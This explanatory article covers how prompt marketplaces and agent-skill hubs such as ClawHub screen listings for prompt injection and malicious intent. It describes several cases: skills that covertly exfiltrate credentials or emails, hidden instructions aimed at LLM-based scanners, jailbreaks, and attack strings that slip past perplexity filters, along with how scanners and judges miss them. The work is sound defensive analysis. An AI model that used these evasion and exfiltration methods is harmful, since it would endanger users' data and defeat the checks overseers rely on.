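# Screening shared prompts for injection and malicious intent

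## What is a platform looking for when it screens a shared prompt?

A shared prompt is a set of instructions for a large language model that one person publishes for others to use. People have swapped such prompts on forums and chat servers since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and websites and marketplaces now host a very large number of them. Almost anyone can publish on these sites and users seldom know the author, so some platforms run a scanner, an automated check that labels each item safe, suspicious or malicious. Some scanners apply pattern rules, which are fixed tests for particular words, code or file features. Others measure how improbable the text is under a language model, or use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score texts as attacks. Others use an LLM judge, a general language model that reads the item and gives a verdict. With any of these methods, a platform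 must first decide what it wants to catch, and the possible targets differ considerably.

### What a user installs

One published item is a listing, and listings come as plain prompts, custom assistants or agent skills.

A plain prompt is text that the user copies into a chat. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of extending a model, notes that the model interprets this text and runs no code. The user exposes whatever they paste into the conversation and places some trust in the output.

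A custom assistant runs on the platform's servers. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, divide it into metadata (name, description, instructions), knowledge files that the author uploads, and an optional connection to a third-party service. The largest marketplace they sampled is OpenAI's GPT Store, for which Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, cite OpenAI's figure of over three million assistants. Su and colleagues complain that many have only a short, general description. The instructions are usually hidden, so Hou and colleagues had to reverse-engineer them, and obtained them for 22,961 of the 663,119 GPT Store assistants in their data. Someone who uses a custom assistant shares the conversation and whatever else the connected service collects. Of the service connections that Hou and colleagues examined, 29% collected sensitive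 data beyond what the privacy policies declared.

An agent skill goes further because it is read by an AI agent, which can run commands, open files and call other services. The skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, often with scripts and reference documents. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) lists several hubs for skills, including ClawHub, SkillsMP and skills.sh. A skill is installed by copying it into the right directory. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that the agent at first sees only a name, a location and a short description, and loads the full instructions when it judges that they fit the task. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), an installed skill works inside the agent's session with the command line, files, network access and credentials that the agent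 already has, and it can direct the agent without asking the user to confirm each action. The security researcher Ian Ahl, quoted by The Hacker News in February 2026, said that a malicious browser extension compromises one system, while a malicious skill potentially compromises every system for which the agent has credentials.

A listing that summarizes meeting transcripts might include one line that tells the model to send the summary to an outside address. In a plain prompt, that line does little because a chat model without tools cannot send anything. In a custom assistant, a connected service can send the summary. In a skill, the agent can send it from the user's own email account and could attach any file the user can open. Most of the 2026 evidence on screening concerns skills, and only part of it applies to plain prompts. Findings about how hard it is to infer intent from text should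 still apply, but findings about bundled malware should not.

### Four different problems

The author of the listing may intend to harm the user. In the meeting-notes case, the author owns the address and reads the summaries. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes this as inverting the usual assumption in program analysis that the developer is trustworthy, since a skill's author may be the attacker and the agent faithfully carries out what the author wrote. Liu and colleagues call a skill malicious when it shows at least one harmful behaviour from a list that includes credential theft, unauthorised data transfer and undocumented functions, and its implementation points to intentional abuse rather than a bug.

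A listing can also be openly intended to produce harmful output. The clearest case is the jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model past its safeguards. People install jailbreaks knowingly, so the platform is looking for a policy violation rather than deception. Some skills raise a similar policy question. Eighty of the flagged skills that Etteib and colleagues reviewed were tools for offensive security work or dual use, which attack neither the agent nor its user.

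Or the listing is honest and somebody else has tampered with it. Hou and colleagues allow for well-meant assistants that an attacker later compromises and fills with malicious features. In this version the meeting-notes author is innocent, and a stranger added the outside address. (A stranger could also plant commands in the meeting transcript. Those arrive only when the user runs the prompt, long after the platform has scanned it.)

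Finally, a listing may contain text that its author wrote for the scanner, which matters when the scanner is a language model. Etteib and colleagues recount a precedent in academic publishing, where authors hid instructions in submitted manuscripts to get favourable reviews from reviewers who had delegated the reading to a model. Similar instructions in a listing are meant to change the scanner's verdict and do nothing to the user directly.

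Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not authorise. Malicious intent is the author's aim of harming the user or others. Either can occur without the other. The tampered meeting-notes listing contains an injection, but its author meant no harm. A skill whose bundled script copies the user's passwords is malicious even if its written instructions never override the user's or operator's.

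Many malicious skills seem not to involve injection. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 82 skills that hid a harmful function behind an ordinary-looking one, and assigned each a primary goal: 35 aimed at stealing credentials, 34 at installing malware and only 2 at prompt injection. The figure of 2 may leave out skills that use injection for another goal, since a skill that steals passwords through a covert instruction is counted as credential theft. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories, likewise concludes that most are ordinary software supply-chain abuse in a new setting. Liu and colleagues labelled techniques instead of goals, on skills from other registries, and found that manipulating the agent through instructions in the documentation was one of two dominant strategies. So malicious skills use injection fairly often, even though it is seldom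 their main goal.

### From jailbreaks to malware, 2023 to 2026

The first large study of shared prompts, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), was about jailbreaks. It collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and in open datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from tags added by platform users. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 and agreed almost perfectly. The overall share of 9% is a poor guide to prompts in general, because several of the sources existed only to collect jailbreaks. On *FlowGPT*, a general prompt-sharing site, 405 of 8,754 prompts were jailbreaks, or just under 5%. Most jailbreaks were shared on Discord and Reddit until August 2023, but from September over 75% of new ones appeared on prompt websites, which could in principle screen them.

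Hou and colleagues followed in 2024 with a study of 786,036 custom assistants from six stores, and reported a far higher number for the same site: 54% of the FlowGPT assistants they analysed had "malicious intent". They collected 34,345 assistants from every category on FlowGPT's homepage, but could analyse only the 24,983 whose creators had made their instructions public. They flagged 13,562 of those. To be flagged, an assistant had to be identified both by a language model that scored its instructions for 14 kinds of toxic content and by a dictionary check that required at least two toxic words. The words that matched most often were sexual, violent or profane, including "love", "fight" and "power". The study therefore mostly measured adult and violent role-play. That is a legitimate concern for a platform with content rules, but it has little to do with theft from users, and the 54% cannot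 be compared with the 5% that Shen and colleagues found by looking for jailbreak tags.

Attacks on the user became prominent with skills. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent *Claude Code* in October 2025, and Liu and colleagues counted over 98,000 indexed in community registries within three months. In February 2026 the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source assistant *OpenClaw*. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. According to The Hacker News (2026), the documentation for that campaign's skills listed a fake prerequisite that installed password-stealing malware on the user's computer. The text relied on the trust of whoever followed the setup steps, so a detector for injected commands would have found little.

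An OpenClaw agent and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, carried out Koi's audit, and Koi says Yomtov validated every finding. Koi sells scanning products and announced a new one in the same report, and it gives no estimate of its own error rate. An update of 16 February raised the count to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, which lowers the share from 12% to a little under 8%. Liu and colleagues found a much smaller share in two other registries in January 2026. They used pattern rules and a language model to narrow 98,380 skills to 4,287 suspects, then ran those in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials. After manual review, they confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. The true share could be higher, because nobody tested the skills that matched no pattern. The gap between 12% and 0.16% probably reflects who was uploading at the time as much as the difference in method. One campaign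 accounts for nearly all of Koi's first count, and one actor for 54% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

OpenClaw responded by having every published skill scanned, while its maintainers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet".

### Instructions among instructions

Researchers built most injection detectors for assistants that summarise a web page or read an email, rather than for screening shared prompts. In that setting, the user's request is the instruction, and the page or email is data. Data should not contain commands to the model, so any command found there is suspicious, whatever its content. Etteib and colleagues review the main families of defence and find the same premise in each. Some detectors monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it has started following a new instruction. Some training methods teach a model to prefer the clean instruction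 over the inserted one. Some system designs keep untrusted text away from the component that decides on actions.

A shared prompt consists entirely of instructions. "Summarise the transcript", "list the decisions" and "send the result to this address" are all commands from the same author, and all of them are supposed to take effect. A detector that reacts to commands will therefore react to every honest listing as well. Etteib and colleagues tested *Attention Tracker*, a detector that monitors the parts of a model specialised in following instructions. On a small set of skills they had labelled by hand, it scored 0.564, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Known-answer detection, which checks whether a text distracts a model from a small planted task, should have the same problem, since a good shared prompt is meant to take over the model.

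Honest and malicious listings both contain instructions, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, locates it in the relationship between a skill's declared purpose, the authority it requests and the context in which the agent works. In the meeting-notes listing, the line that emails each summary is a legitimate feature if the description mentions the emails and the user enters the address of their own team's archive, but the same line is theft if the description mentions only summaries and the address belongs to the author. A scanner that examines only the line cannot tell these cases apart, and even one that compares it with the description cannot determine who owns the address or whether the user chose it.

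Liu and colleagues make the same point about code. A script that reads environment variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords and access keys, may be doing ordinary configuration or covertly collecting secrets. They therefore ran the code they suspected instead of only reading it.

Comparing the description with the instructions helps, but it can flag harmless prompts and miss malicious ones. Hou and colleagues scored 42,892 assistants for consistency between the two and found that 35% fell below their cut-off, frequently because details differed or information was missing. A malicious author can also disclose the behaviour while lying about its purpose. One skill that Etteib and colleagues confirmed as malicious was presented as a deployment tool. Its text stated openly that it would package configuration files and upload them, without asking for approval, to what it called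 shared team storage. The files included the user's passwords and keys, and the storage belonged to the attacker.

Human reviewers struggle with this too. Two of the researchers, with three and five years of experience in computer security, independently read in full 359 skills that their scanner had flagged. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were offensive or dual-use tools, and 27 were false alarms. They still disagreed on the other 121, a third of the total. Any figure for a scanner's accuracy on real listings depends on labels like these.

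### Counting a scanner's mistakes

Suppose a platform holds 10,000 listings, of which 100 are malicious, and a scanner produces these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the scanner flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, 90 of 585, or about 15%, so a moderator reviewing the flags would find most of them harmless.

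Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common malicious listings are. The same scanner's precision would rise to about 71% in a marketplace where 12% of listings are malicious, as in Koi's first audit, and fall below 3% at the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Precision on a test set that is half malicious is therefore a poor predictor of precision on a live platform.

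Most scanners give each listing a score, and the platform flags listings that score above a threshold it sets. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more over-blocking, where harmless text is flagged because it resembles an attack. (Several of the 27 false alarms above were skills that warn users about malware.) Etteib and colleagues chose a very high threshold for their marketplace scan because people had to check every alarm. In the laboratory, that threshold flagged 11 of 21 malicious skills and none of 120 harmless ones. It did produce false alarms on the live marketplaces, so a threshold that produces none on test data may still produce them elsewhere.

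Their precision on live skills was 83%, excluding the disputed cases and the 80 offensive or dual-use tools. It rises to 89% if those tools count as correct flags and falls to 55% if they count as mistakes, as they might on a platform that permits security tools.

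## How does a listing get from upload to a verdict?

ClawHub seems to have published more than any other marketplace about how it screens listings. In mid-2026, three scanners checked each new skill for risky patterns, known malware and excessive authority. A language model then read the skill alongside the scanners' results and gave a verdict, all before the skill appeared in the catalogue. Koc and colleagues describe the process in detail, and OpenClaw gives a shorter account on its blog.

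In one version of the meeting-notes skill discussed earlier, the description mentions only summaries, but one line of the instructions emails each summary to the author. The scan begins when the author uploads the skill's folder or links to a repository that contains it.

### Pattern rules

ClawHub's static analysis applies pattern rules to the text and code of a skill without running anything. The simplest pattern rule is a list of forbidden phrases. More often a rule describes a shape, such as any string that looks like an access key, or any command that downloads a script and runs it at once. These were the ten most common findings among the 67,453 public skills in the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May 2026:

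| What the rule found | Skills |
|---|---|
| Dangerous ways of running commands | 1,428 |
| Access to credentials in environment variables | 1,298 |
| Passwords or keys written into the files | 1,219 |
| Code that generates and runs further code | 451 |
| Prompt-injection instructions | 433 |
| Installation from untrusted sources | 250 |
| Destructive delete commands | 201 |
| Possible data theft | 181 |
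| Weak checks on encrypted connections | 166 |
| Secrets exposed in command arguments | 121 |

A few rules cover more serious problems, such as cryptocurrency mining (29 skills). In all, static analysis marked 4,434 skills (6.6%) as suspicious or malicious.

Pattern rules cost little to run because they need no model or outside service. The low cost matters because OpenClaw runs its full set of checks on thousands of publishing events a day, and says the language model uses millions of tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge). Rules are also easy to audit. The same files always produce the same findings, and each finding can include the name of the rule that matched, so an author can look up what triggered it and a maintainer can correct a bad rule.

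The main weakness of pattern-matching rules is that they match text regardless of its purpose. A phrase that tells a model to disregard its instructions may be an attack or an example in a security lesson, and the rule flags it either way. Exempting quoted text would not solve this, since a model may obey a quoted command too. Koc and colleagues mention a skill that contained such a stock phrase and had also been flagged as malware. ClawHub left it at "suspicious" until a person could review it.

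Another ClawHub listing is a scanner for skills, so it contains a list of the threat patterns it searches for. According to the assessment on its ClawHub audit page, the listing makes no injection attempt, because the script only reads files and compares them with the list. Pattern rules could not have established this. Plain prompts have the same problem, because a prompt that teaches a model to recognise injection usually has to include examples of it.

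Rules also have to be narrow. Koc and colleagues ran a deliberately broad keyword search over the same skills and found that 80% mentioned operations involving sensitive data or something close to sending it out. A rule that fired on such words would flag most of the marketplace. ClawHub's rules are much more specific, so they miss whatever their writers did not anticipate. The meeting-notes skill might well pass, since sending an email is ordinary behaviour for an agent.

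For these reasons, OpenClaw gives the rules little power. According to the July 2026 version of *Security Audits*, a page in OpenClaw's user documentation, static findings are internal context for the final review and cannot block an installation by themselves.

### Known malware

Google's VirusTotal collects verdicts from about seventy antivirus engines and from services that track the reputation of web addresses. ClawHub began using it in February 2026. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill's files into an archive, always in the same way, and computes the archive's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. If VirusTotal already has an analysis for that hash, ClawHub gets the result immediately. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive for a scan.

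The fresh scan includes Code Insight, a tool that uses Google's Gemini model to read the files and describe their behaviour. OpenClaw uploads whole skills so that the model gets "a complete picture of the skill's behavior", according to a statement quoted in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026). The picture is not quite complete, because the model only reads the skill and does not observe it running.

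VirusTotal is good at recognising malicious files and addresses that somebody has reported before. Koc and colleagues say it does not detect the intent behind instructions to an agent, overly broad authority, or behaviour that the author has not properly disclosed. Most listings also contain little for the engines to scan. Only 20% of the skills in the dataset came with any file besides the main instructions, and only 10% included code. The meeting-notes skill contains no malware, so the engines would probably mark it clean.

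### Instructions and authority

*SkillSpector*, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, is meant to cover that gap. It uses fixed checks and a language model to examine a skill's instructions, declared capabilities and metadata. It looks for hidden instructions, more access than the task needs, and differences between the skill's description and what it does. For example, it should flag a skill that sends an email not mentioned in its description.

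SkillSpector does not observe the skill running, may not read all the bundled code, and has no information about malware reputation. It also falls back to its fixed checks when the user has not connected a language model, according to the README for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a program that lets anyone run these scanners. Two people who scan the same skill may therefore get different results.

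SkillSpector outputs a score and a list of advisories, each with a severity. In the May snapshot, 32,856 skills, or 49% of the marketplace, had a positive SkillSpector result. The most common category, with 9,641 skills, was requesting more access to tools than the skill should need. Another 5,084 involved "tool poisoning", where a tool's description may manipulate the agent that reads it.

An advisory describes how much damage a skill could do if something went wrong, whether through malice or by accident. It doesn't accuse the author of wrongdoing, so advisories can be common without making the scanner useless. One skill in the dataset copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the desktop app's existing login session. SkillSpector gave it a score of 100, but ClawHub's verdict was still "clean" because the skill discloses what it does. About a third of all clean skills carry an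 advisory.

Koc and colleagues support this reading by noting that the category for data leaving the user's machine appears in more clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996). But there are many more clean skills overall, and the finding is somewhat more common among suspicious skills (about 3.9%) than clean ones (about 2.9%). Dangerous code execution is still much more strongly associated with a worse verdict, appearing in 5.2% of suspicious skills and 0.7% of clean ones.

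### The verdict

The final step is ClawScan, ClawHub's own review. A language model, almost always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, receives a copy of the skill along with the scanner results, metadata, provenance (who published the skill and from what source) and record of earlier moderation. The model can open the skill's files, and it returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious with a confidence level.

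OpenClaw describes the main test as coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, description, requested authority and content fit together as a user would expect. Access to passwords or the command line does not count against a skill that needs and declares it. ClawScan should detect that the meeting-notes skill emails its summaries without disclosing that it does so. It could not confirm who owns the address, although provenance might help a little, for instance if the publisher's account were new and linked to no source code.

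ClawScan does not run the skill either, so no stage fully covers what an agent does when it follows the instructions. Koc and colleagues say that running each skill in an isolated environment would give the most accurate signal but is expensive and hard to do for a whole registry.

OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, a documentation page from May 2026, defines the three verdicts. Clean means ClawHub found no blocking issue, suspicious means a release needs caution or review, and malicious means ClawHub considers it unsafe. In the May snapshot, 61.9% of skills were clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. These are the model's verdicts, and no human confirmed them. The snapshot also contains only skills that were still public, so its count of 206 malicious skills is a poor estimate of how many malicious skills people upload.

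The "suspicious" verdict covers a wide range of skills. In March 2026, ClawScan gave it to ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026), a supposed security tool. The documentation described a VirusTotal connection and requested a key for it, but the code only ran some local checks and exempted itself from them. That could be deception or an unfinished product. A well-known OpenClaw maintainer received the same verdict for a skill that controls a Roku television. Nobody suggests he meant any harm, but the skill included ways to send commands remotely that its description did not properly disclose. OpenClaw also mentions a skill that ClawScan called suspicious rather than malicious despite 173 SkillSpector findings.

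The verdict "malicious" also covers violations of marketplace policy, not just attacks on users. ClawScan applied it to a browser automation skill that openly promoted getting past websites' bot defences. Such a skill doesn't target the person who installs it, but ClawHub bans it under OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, which also excludes fraud, covert surveillance, sexually explicit content and tools for evading bans. In 50 of the 206 malicious cases, no scanner had flagged the skill, and Koc and colleagues attribute those verdicts to provenance, metadata and moderation context.

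### What users see and what ClawHub blocks

The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that from February 2026, ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight found benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub also rescanned every active skill daily, in case a harmless one later became harmful.

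In spring 2026, a listing page showed VirusTotal's result next to OpenClaw's. ClawHub's *Moderation* skill, for example, consists only of written advice on moderating user content, so it is close to a plain prompt. Both results for it were "benign". OpenClaw's explanation was that the name and description matched the instructions and that the skill requested no credentials or unexpected programs.

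By July the documentation described a fuller audit page with two scales. The audit status indicates how users should react. It can be "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", and there are further labels for audits that are pending or have failed. The risk level (low, medium or high) indicates how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account may get "Review" and "Medium" even if it works exactly as described. OpenClaw gives no rule for converting ClawScan's three verdicts into these labels. The page also leaves out findings in which ClawScan has low confidence, so the scanners may have reported something even when the page shows no findings.

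A listing can receive a "Review" for mundane reasons. ClawHub's *TencentCloud Image AIGC Detection* (2026) received one in March because its metadata did not list the credentials it needed and it lacked proper installation instructions. The skill itself appeared to work correctly.

Each skill also has a *Skill Card*, in a format from NVIDIA, which records who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information rather than taking it from the author's description. Cryptographic signing, which would let users check that a skill had not changed since its review, was still a proposal when Koc and colleagues wrote.

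A malicious verdict stops people from installing a skill, but an advisory or a suspicious verdict normally does not. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells publishers notified of a malicious verdict to download the scan results, correct the skill and upload a new version. This lets honest publishers fix a blocked skill, but the scan results also show dishonest publishers what the scanners detected. For severe findings or policy breaches, moderators can hide a listing or make the publisher's future uploads start out hidden. They can lift the hold if the finding turns out to be false.

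### Changes since June 2026

The biggest change concerns VirusTotal. OpenClaw's July documentation still listed it as one of three parts of the audit page, and described it as supporting evidence that does not replace ClawScan's analysis. Yet the configuration in the ClawScan README of 17 July, described there as matching ClawHub's production system, contains only SkillSpector, the static rules and GPT-5.5. By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* no longer had a section on VirusTotal and gave no reason for the removal.

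ClawHub may still use VirusTotal somewhere in the process. If it does not, the loss could be significant, because VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills in May and neither of the other two scanners checks files against known malware.

The November page instead lists a new scanner, *A.I.G*, from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It searches a skill's instructions for vulnerability patterns, so it overlaps more with SkillSpector than with VirusTotal. It passes the evidence to ClawScan and cannot block a skill by itself. The version in use cannot inspect compiled Python code, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain any until Tencent fixes the problem.

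OpenClaw has also automated some penalties for publishers. The moderation page from June did not mention this, but by November ClawHub was checking accounts daily for signs of abuse and could send warnings automatically. If an account still exceeds the abuse threshold after the deadline in the warning, ClawHub may act against it without a further decision by staff. OpenClaw excludes its less reliable signals from this process and acknowledges in its usage policy that a signal does not prove abuse by itself.

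### Other platforms

The skill directory skills.sh shows separate audits from three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, whereas ClawHub combines its evidence into one verdict. Users of skills.sh therefore have to decide what to do if the audits differ. Gen's audits follow much the same reasoning as ClawScan. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *edgeone-clawscan* (2026) gave a security skill the status "Pass" and the risk level "Safe", even though it labelled one finding "data exfiltration". The skill sends information about the user's system to its vendor, but its documentation discloses this and the user can turn it off. skills.sh seems to have published little about what happens to a listing that fails.

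Snyk's ratings also appear on the registry Tessl. Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation* page describes a skill that ClawHub's own staff use to manage listings and accounts. Snyk rates its risk "High" and advises against using it without review. That is reasonable advice about a tool with administrative powers, but users could easily mistake it for evidence against the people who wrote the skill.

Anyone can run Cisco's open-source scanner on a folder of skills. It combines pattern rules with code analysis, and users can add an LLM judge, a VirusTotal check and Cisco's AI Defense service. The basic version needs no account or key, so it is cheap to run, but it has no model to interpret a skill's purpose. The ClawScan README shows a test on a deliberately malicious skill from the security company Trail of Bits. The skill is presented as a tool for summarising a spreadsheet file, but it also prints every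 environment variable. Cisco's scanner reported it as safe, while SkillSpector rated it a medium risk and recommended caution. OpenClaw does not say which of Cisco's optional parts were on, so the example is weak evidence of how the scanner performs with all of them on.

Anthropic reviews software for its own directories, including skills. In its April 2026 policy, it says that it checks submissions for safety, security and compatibility, and continues to review them after listing (Anthropic, 2026). This commitment is far less specific than ClawHub's account of its scanners.

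There seems to be no comparable public description of which checks the GPT Store and sites that host plain prompts run, what those checks examine, or what leads to a removal. Parts of ClawHub's process could work on these sites, since pattern rules apply to any text and a language model can compare a prompt with its description. But a plain prompt has no declared permissions or required credentials, and often little description, so there is much less to compare when testing for coherence.

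## What can statistical tests of the text detect?

Statistical tests measure how unusual a text is, so unlike pattern rules, they need no list of forbidden phrases. They can help because text that a computer has optimised or encoded tends to look different from ordinary writing. Perplexity is calculated from a language model's predictions, while the characters-per-token test uses only how a model splits text into pieces. Neither test analyses the content of the request.

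### Perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how well those predictions matched the actual text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

The term p(token | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign keeps the result from being negative. This result is often called surprise, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprise of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 3,000 has about 8. Σ adds up the surprise of all N tokens, dividing by N gives the average, and exp undoes the logarithm. A perplexity of 20 therefore means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as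 if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a harmless example in which a typo raises perplexity far more than a reversal of meaning does. Under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" keeps the meaning but raises the perplexity to 1,045, nearly eight times the original.

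A perplexity score also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, compared GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a model trained on more varied data. GPT-2 gave weaker and less stable estimates for languages other than English, and the detector's false-positive rate rose by about six percentage points. So a platform can't apply one model's threshold to another.

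### Dilution and windows

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens. Of these, 190 are ordinary text with an average surprise of 3 nats, and 10 consecutive tokens are gibberish with an average of 8. The total surprise is 190 × 3 + 10 × 8 = 650 nats, or 3.25 per token. The table shows what a filter would measure, depending on which part of the prompt it scores (the numbers are again invented):

| Part scored | Average surprise | Perplexity |
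|---|---|---|
| The 190 ordinary tokens | 3.00 | 20 |
| The whole prompt | 3.25 | 26 |
| A 50-token window that includes all the gibberish | 4.00 | 55 |
| A 10-token window, half of it gibberish | 5.50 | 245 |
| A 10-token window exactly over the gibberish | 8.00 | 2,980 |

The gibberish raises the score of the whole prompt only from 20 to 26, which is well within the normal variation between harmless texts. In a 2,000-token prompt, the same ten tokens would raise it to less than 21. This is a serious problem for screening listings, because an agent skill's instructions can be long and an attacker may need only a line or two.

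Windowed perplexity avoids the dilution. The filter divides the text into short windows, computes the perplexity of each and uses the highest as the score for the whole text. In the example, that score is over a hundred times the perplexity of the ordinary text if a window falls in the right place. Overlapping windows make this more likely but take more computation.

A long window dilutes an unusual passage, just as the whole prompt did, while a window of one or two tokens reacts to every rare surname or product code. Researchers have not settled on a best size, and it probably depends on both the attack and the model. Google found that 20 tokens worked best in its tests, while other researchers found that 10 did. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) compared six models and found that the best size was 1 token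 for two of them, 10 for three and 15 for the last, and that 20 was consistently worse.

Windows also make the threshold harder to choose, because a longer text has more chances to exceed it. Suppose one harmless window in a thousand scores above the threshold. A 2,000-token skill has 200 windows of 10 tokens, so if the windows were independent, about 18% of harmless skills of that length would have at least one window above the threshold. Real windows are not independent, but the threshold still has to be set using whole texts of realistic length.

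*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) measures perplexity over a sliding 8-token window, using a bigram model instead of a large language model. A bigram model predicts each token from only the one before it. The first calibration used ten million windows of natural text, and the second used complete prompts from a separate dataset. A perplexity threshold of 38,276 let 99.9% of those prompts through. The threshold is so high partly because a bigram model predicts badly, and it would make no sense for a modern language model.

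### Gibberish and fluent attacks

In 2023 perplexity looked like a strong defence against one kind of jailbreak. Researchers had written programs that search for strings of tokens, mostly gibberish, that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a plain perplexity filter and one with a 10-token window against these strings on five models. Neither filter let more than 1% of the attacks through on any model.

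They set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in *AdvBench*, a collection of openly harmful requests, before anyone had added a string. So by design, the filter let through every one of those requests as long as it was in plain English. That was reasonable for their purpose, since a safety-trained model should refuse a plain request. But a platform that wants to keep harmful prompts out of its catalogue has no similar backup when the filter lets one through.

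The plain filter also flagged an average of 6% of a set of ordinary, harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on which of the five models supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting about one harmless request in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

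Jain and colleagues also tried attacks designed both to have low perplexity and to jailbreak the model. About 20% of these got past the windowed filter, but they worked hardly better than a harmful request with nothing added. The search programs of the time could not make a string both fluent and effective, and the researchers left open whether better ones could.

Better attack programs arrived fairly soon. Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 attacks from five such programs, several of which aim for fluent text, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Plain perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The matching makes that result almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence of how a filter would perform on ordinary traffic. Windowed perplexity, with the best window for each model, still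 scored between 0.77 and 0.91 on the same prompts, which is more informative. Many of the attacks looked normal on average but contained short passages that did not.

Google's experience with its Gemini models was worse. In Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the attacker plants instructions in an email or calendar entry to make Gemini reveal private information, such as the user's passport number. The perplexity filter examined only the planted text, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts. In early tests on two versions of Gemini 1.5, it caught 75% and 68.75% of the attacks that contained gibberish. It caught none of the attacks from two other methods, which wrote natural language. (These percentages probably rest on very few texts, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16.)

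The main tests, on Gemini 2.0, used a stricter measure. For each method, Shi and colleagues reported the success rate of the single best attack text with the filter in place. The filter lowered this rate only from 98.6% to 97.8% for the gibberish method and from 100% to 99.8% for one of the fluent methods. For the other fluent method, the rate fell from 96.8% to 65.4%, although they had expected the filter to help only against gibberish. The new measure may explain much of the contrast with the earlier tests, because an attacker needs only one text that works, even if the filter catches three quarters of the gibberish attacks. Shi and colleagues also warn that results on Gemini 1.5 often failed to hold on 2.0.

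Shi and colleagues repeated the test with adaptive attackers, who developed their texts with the filter running. Success rates were then between 62% and 75%. This was lower than before for two of the three methods, and they suspect that the filter gave the attackers' search programs a poor signal to learn from. The filter seems to make automated attacks harder to develop, but it still protects very poorly when at least 62% of them succeed.

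The evidence closest to shared prompts is *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026), an audit that used 100 jailbreaks, most of them from public sources such as Reddit, Discord and GitHub. These are mostly role-plays, invented characters and hypothetical scenarios of the kind that people have shared since 2023, and nobody had adapted them to get past a filter. Pratap and colleagues ran them on six current open models and applied a perplexity detector with a 10-token window at five thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

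The 3,000 records come from only 100 distinct texts, each counted 30 times, so zero detections is compatible with a true recall of up to about 3%. "Never fired" applies only to the perplexity test. Pratap and colleagues report that a separate heuristic, based on token ratios, filtered out 803 records in which perplexity never exceeded the threshold. They say that the jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below the range of harmless text, so no threshold could catch them without discarding most harmless prompts. This is plausible, but they did not test the filter on harmless traffic.

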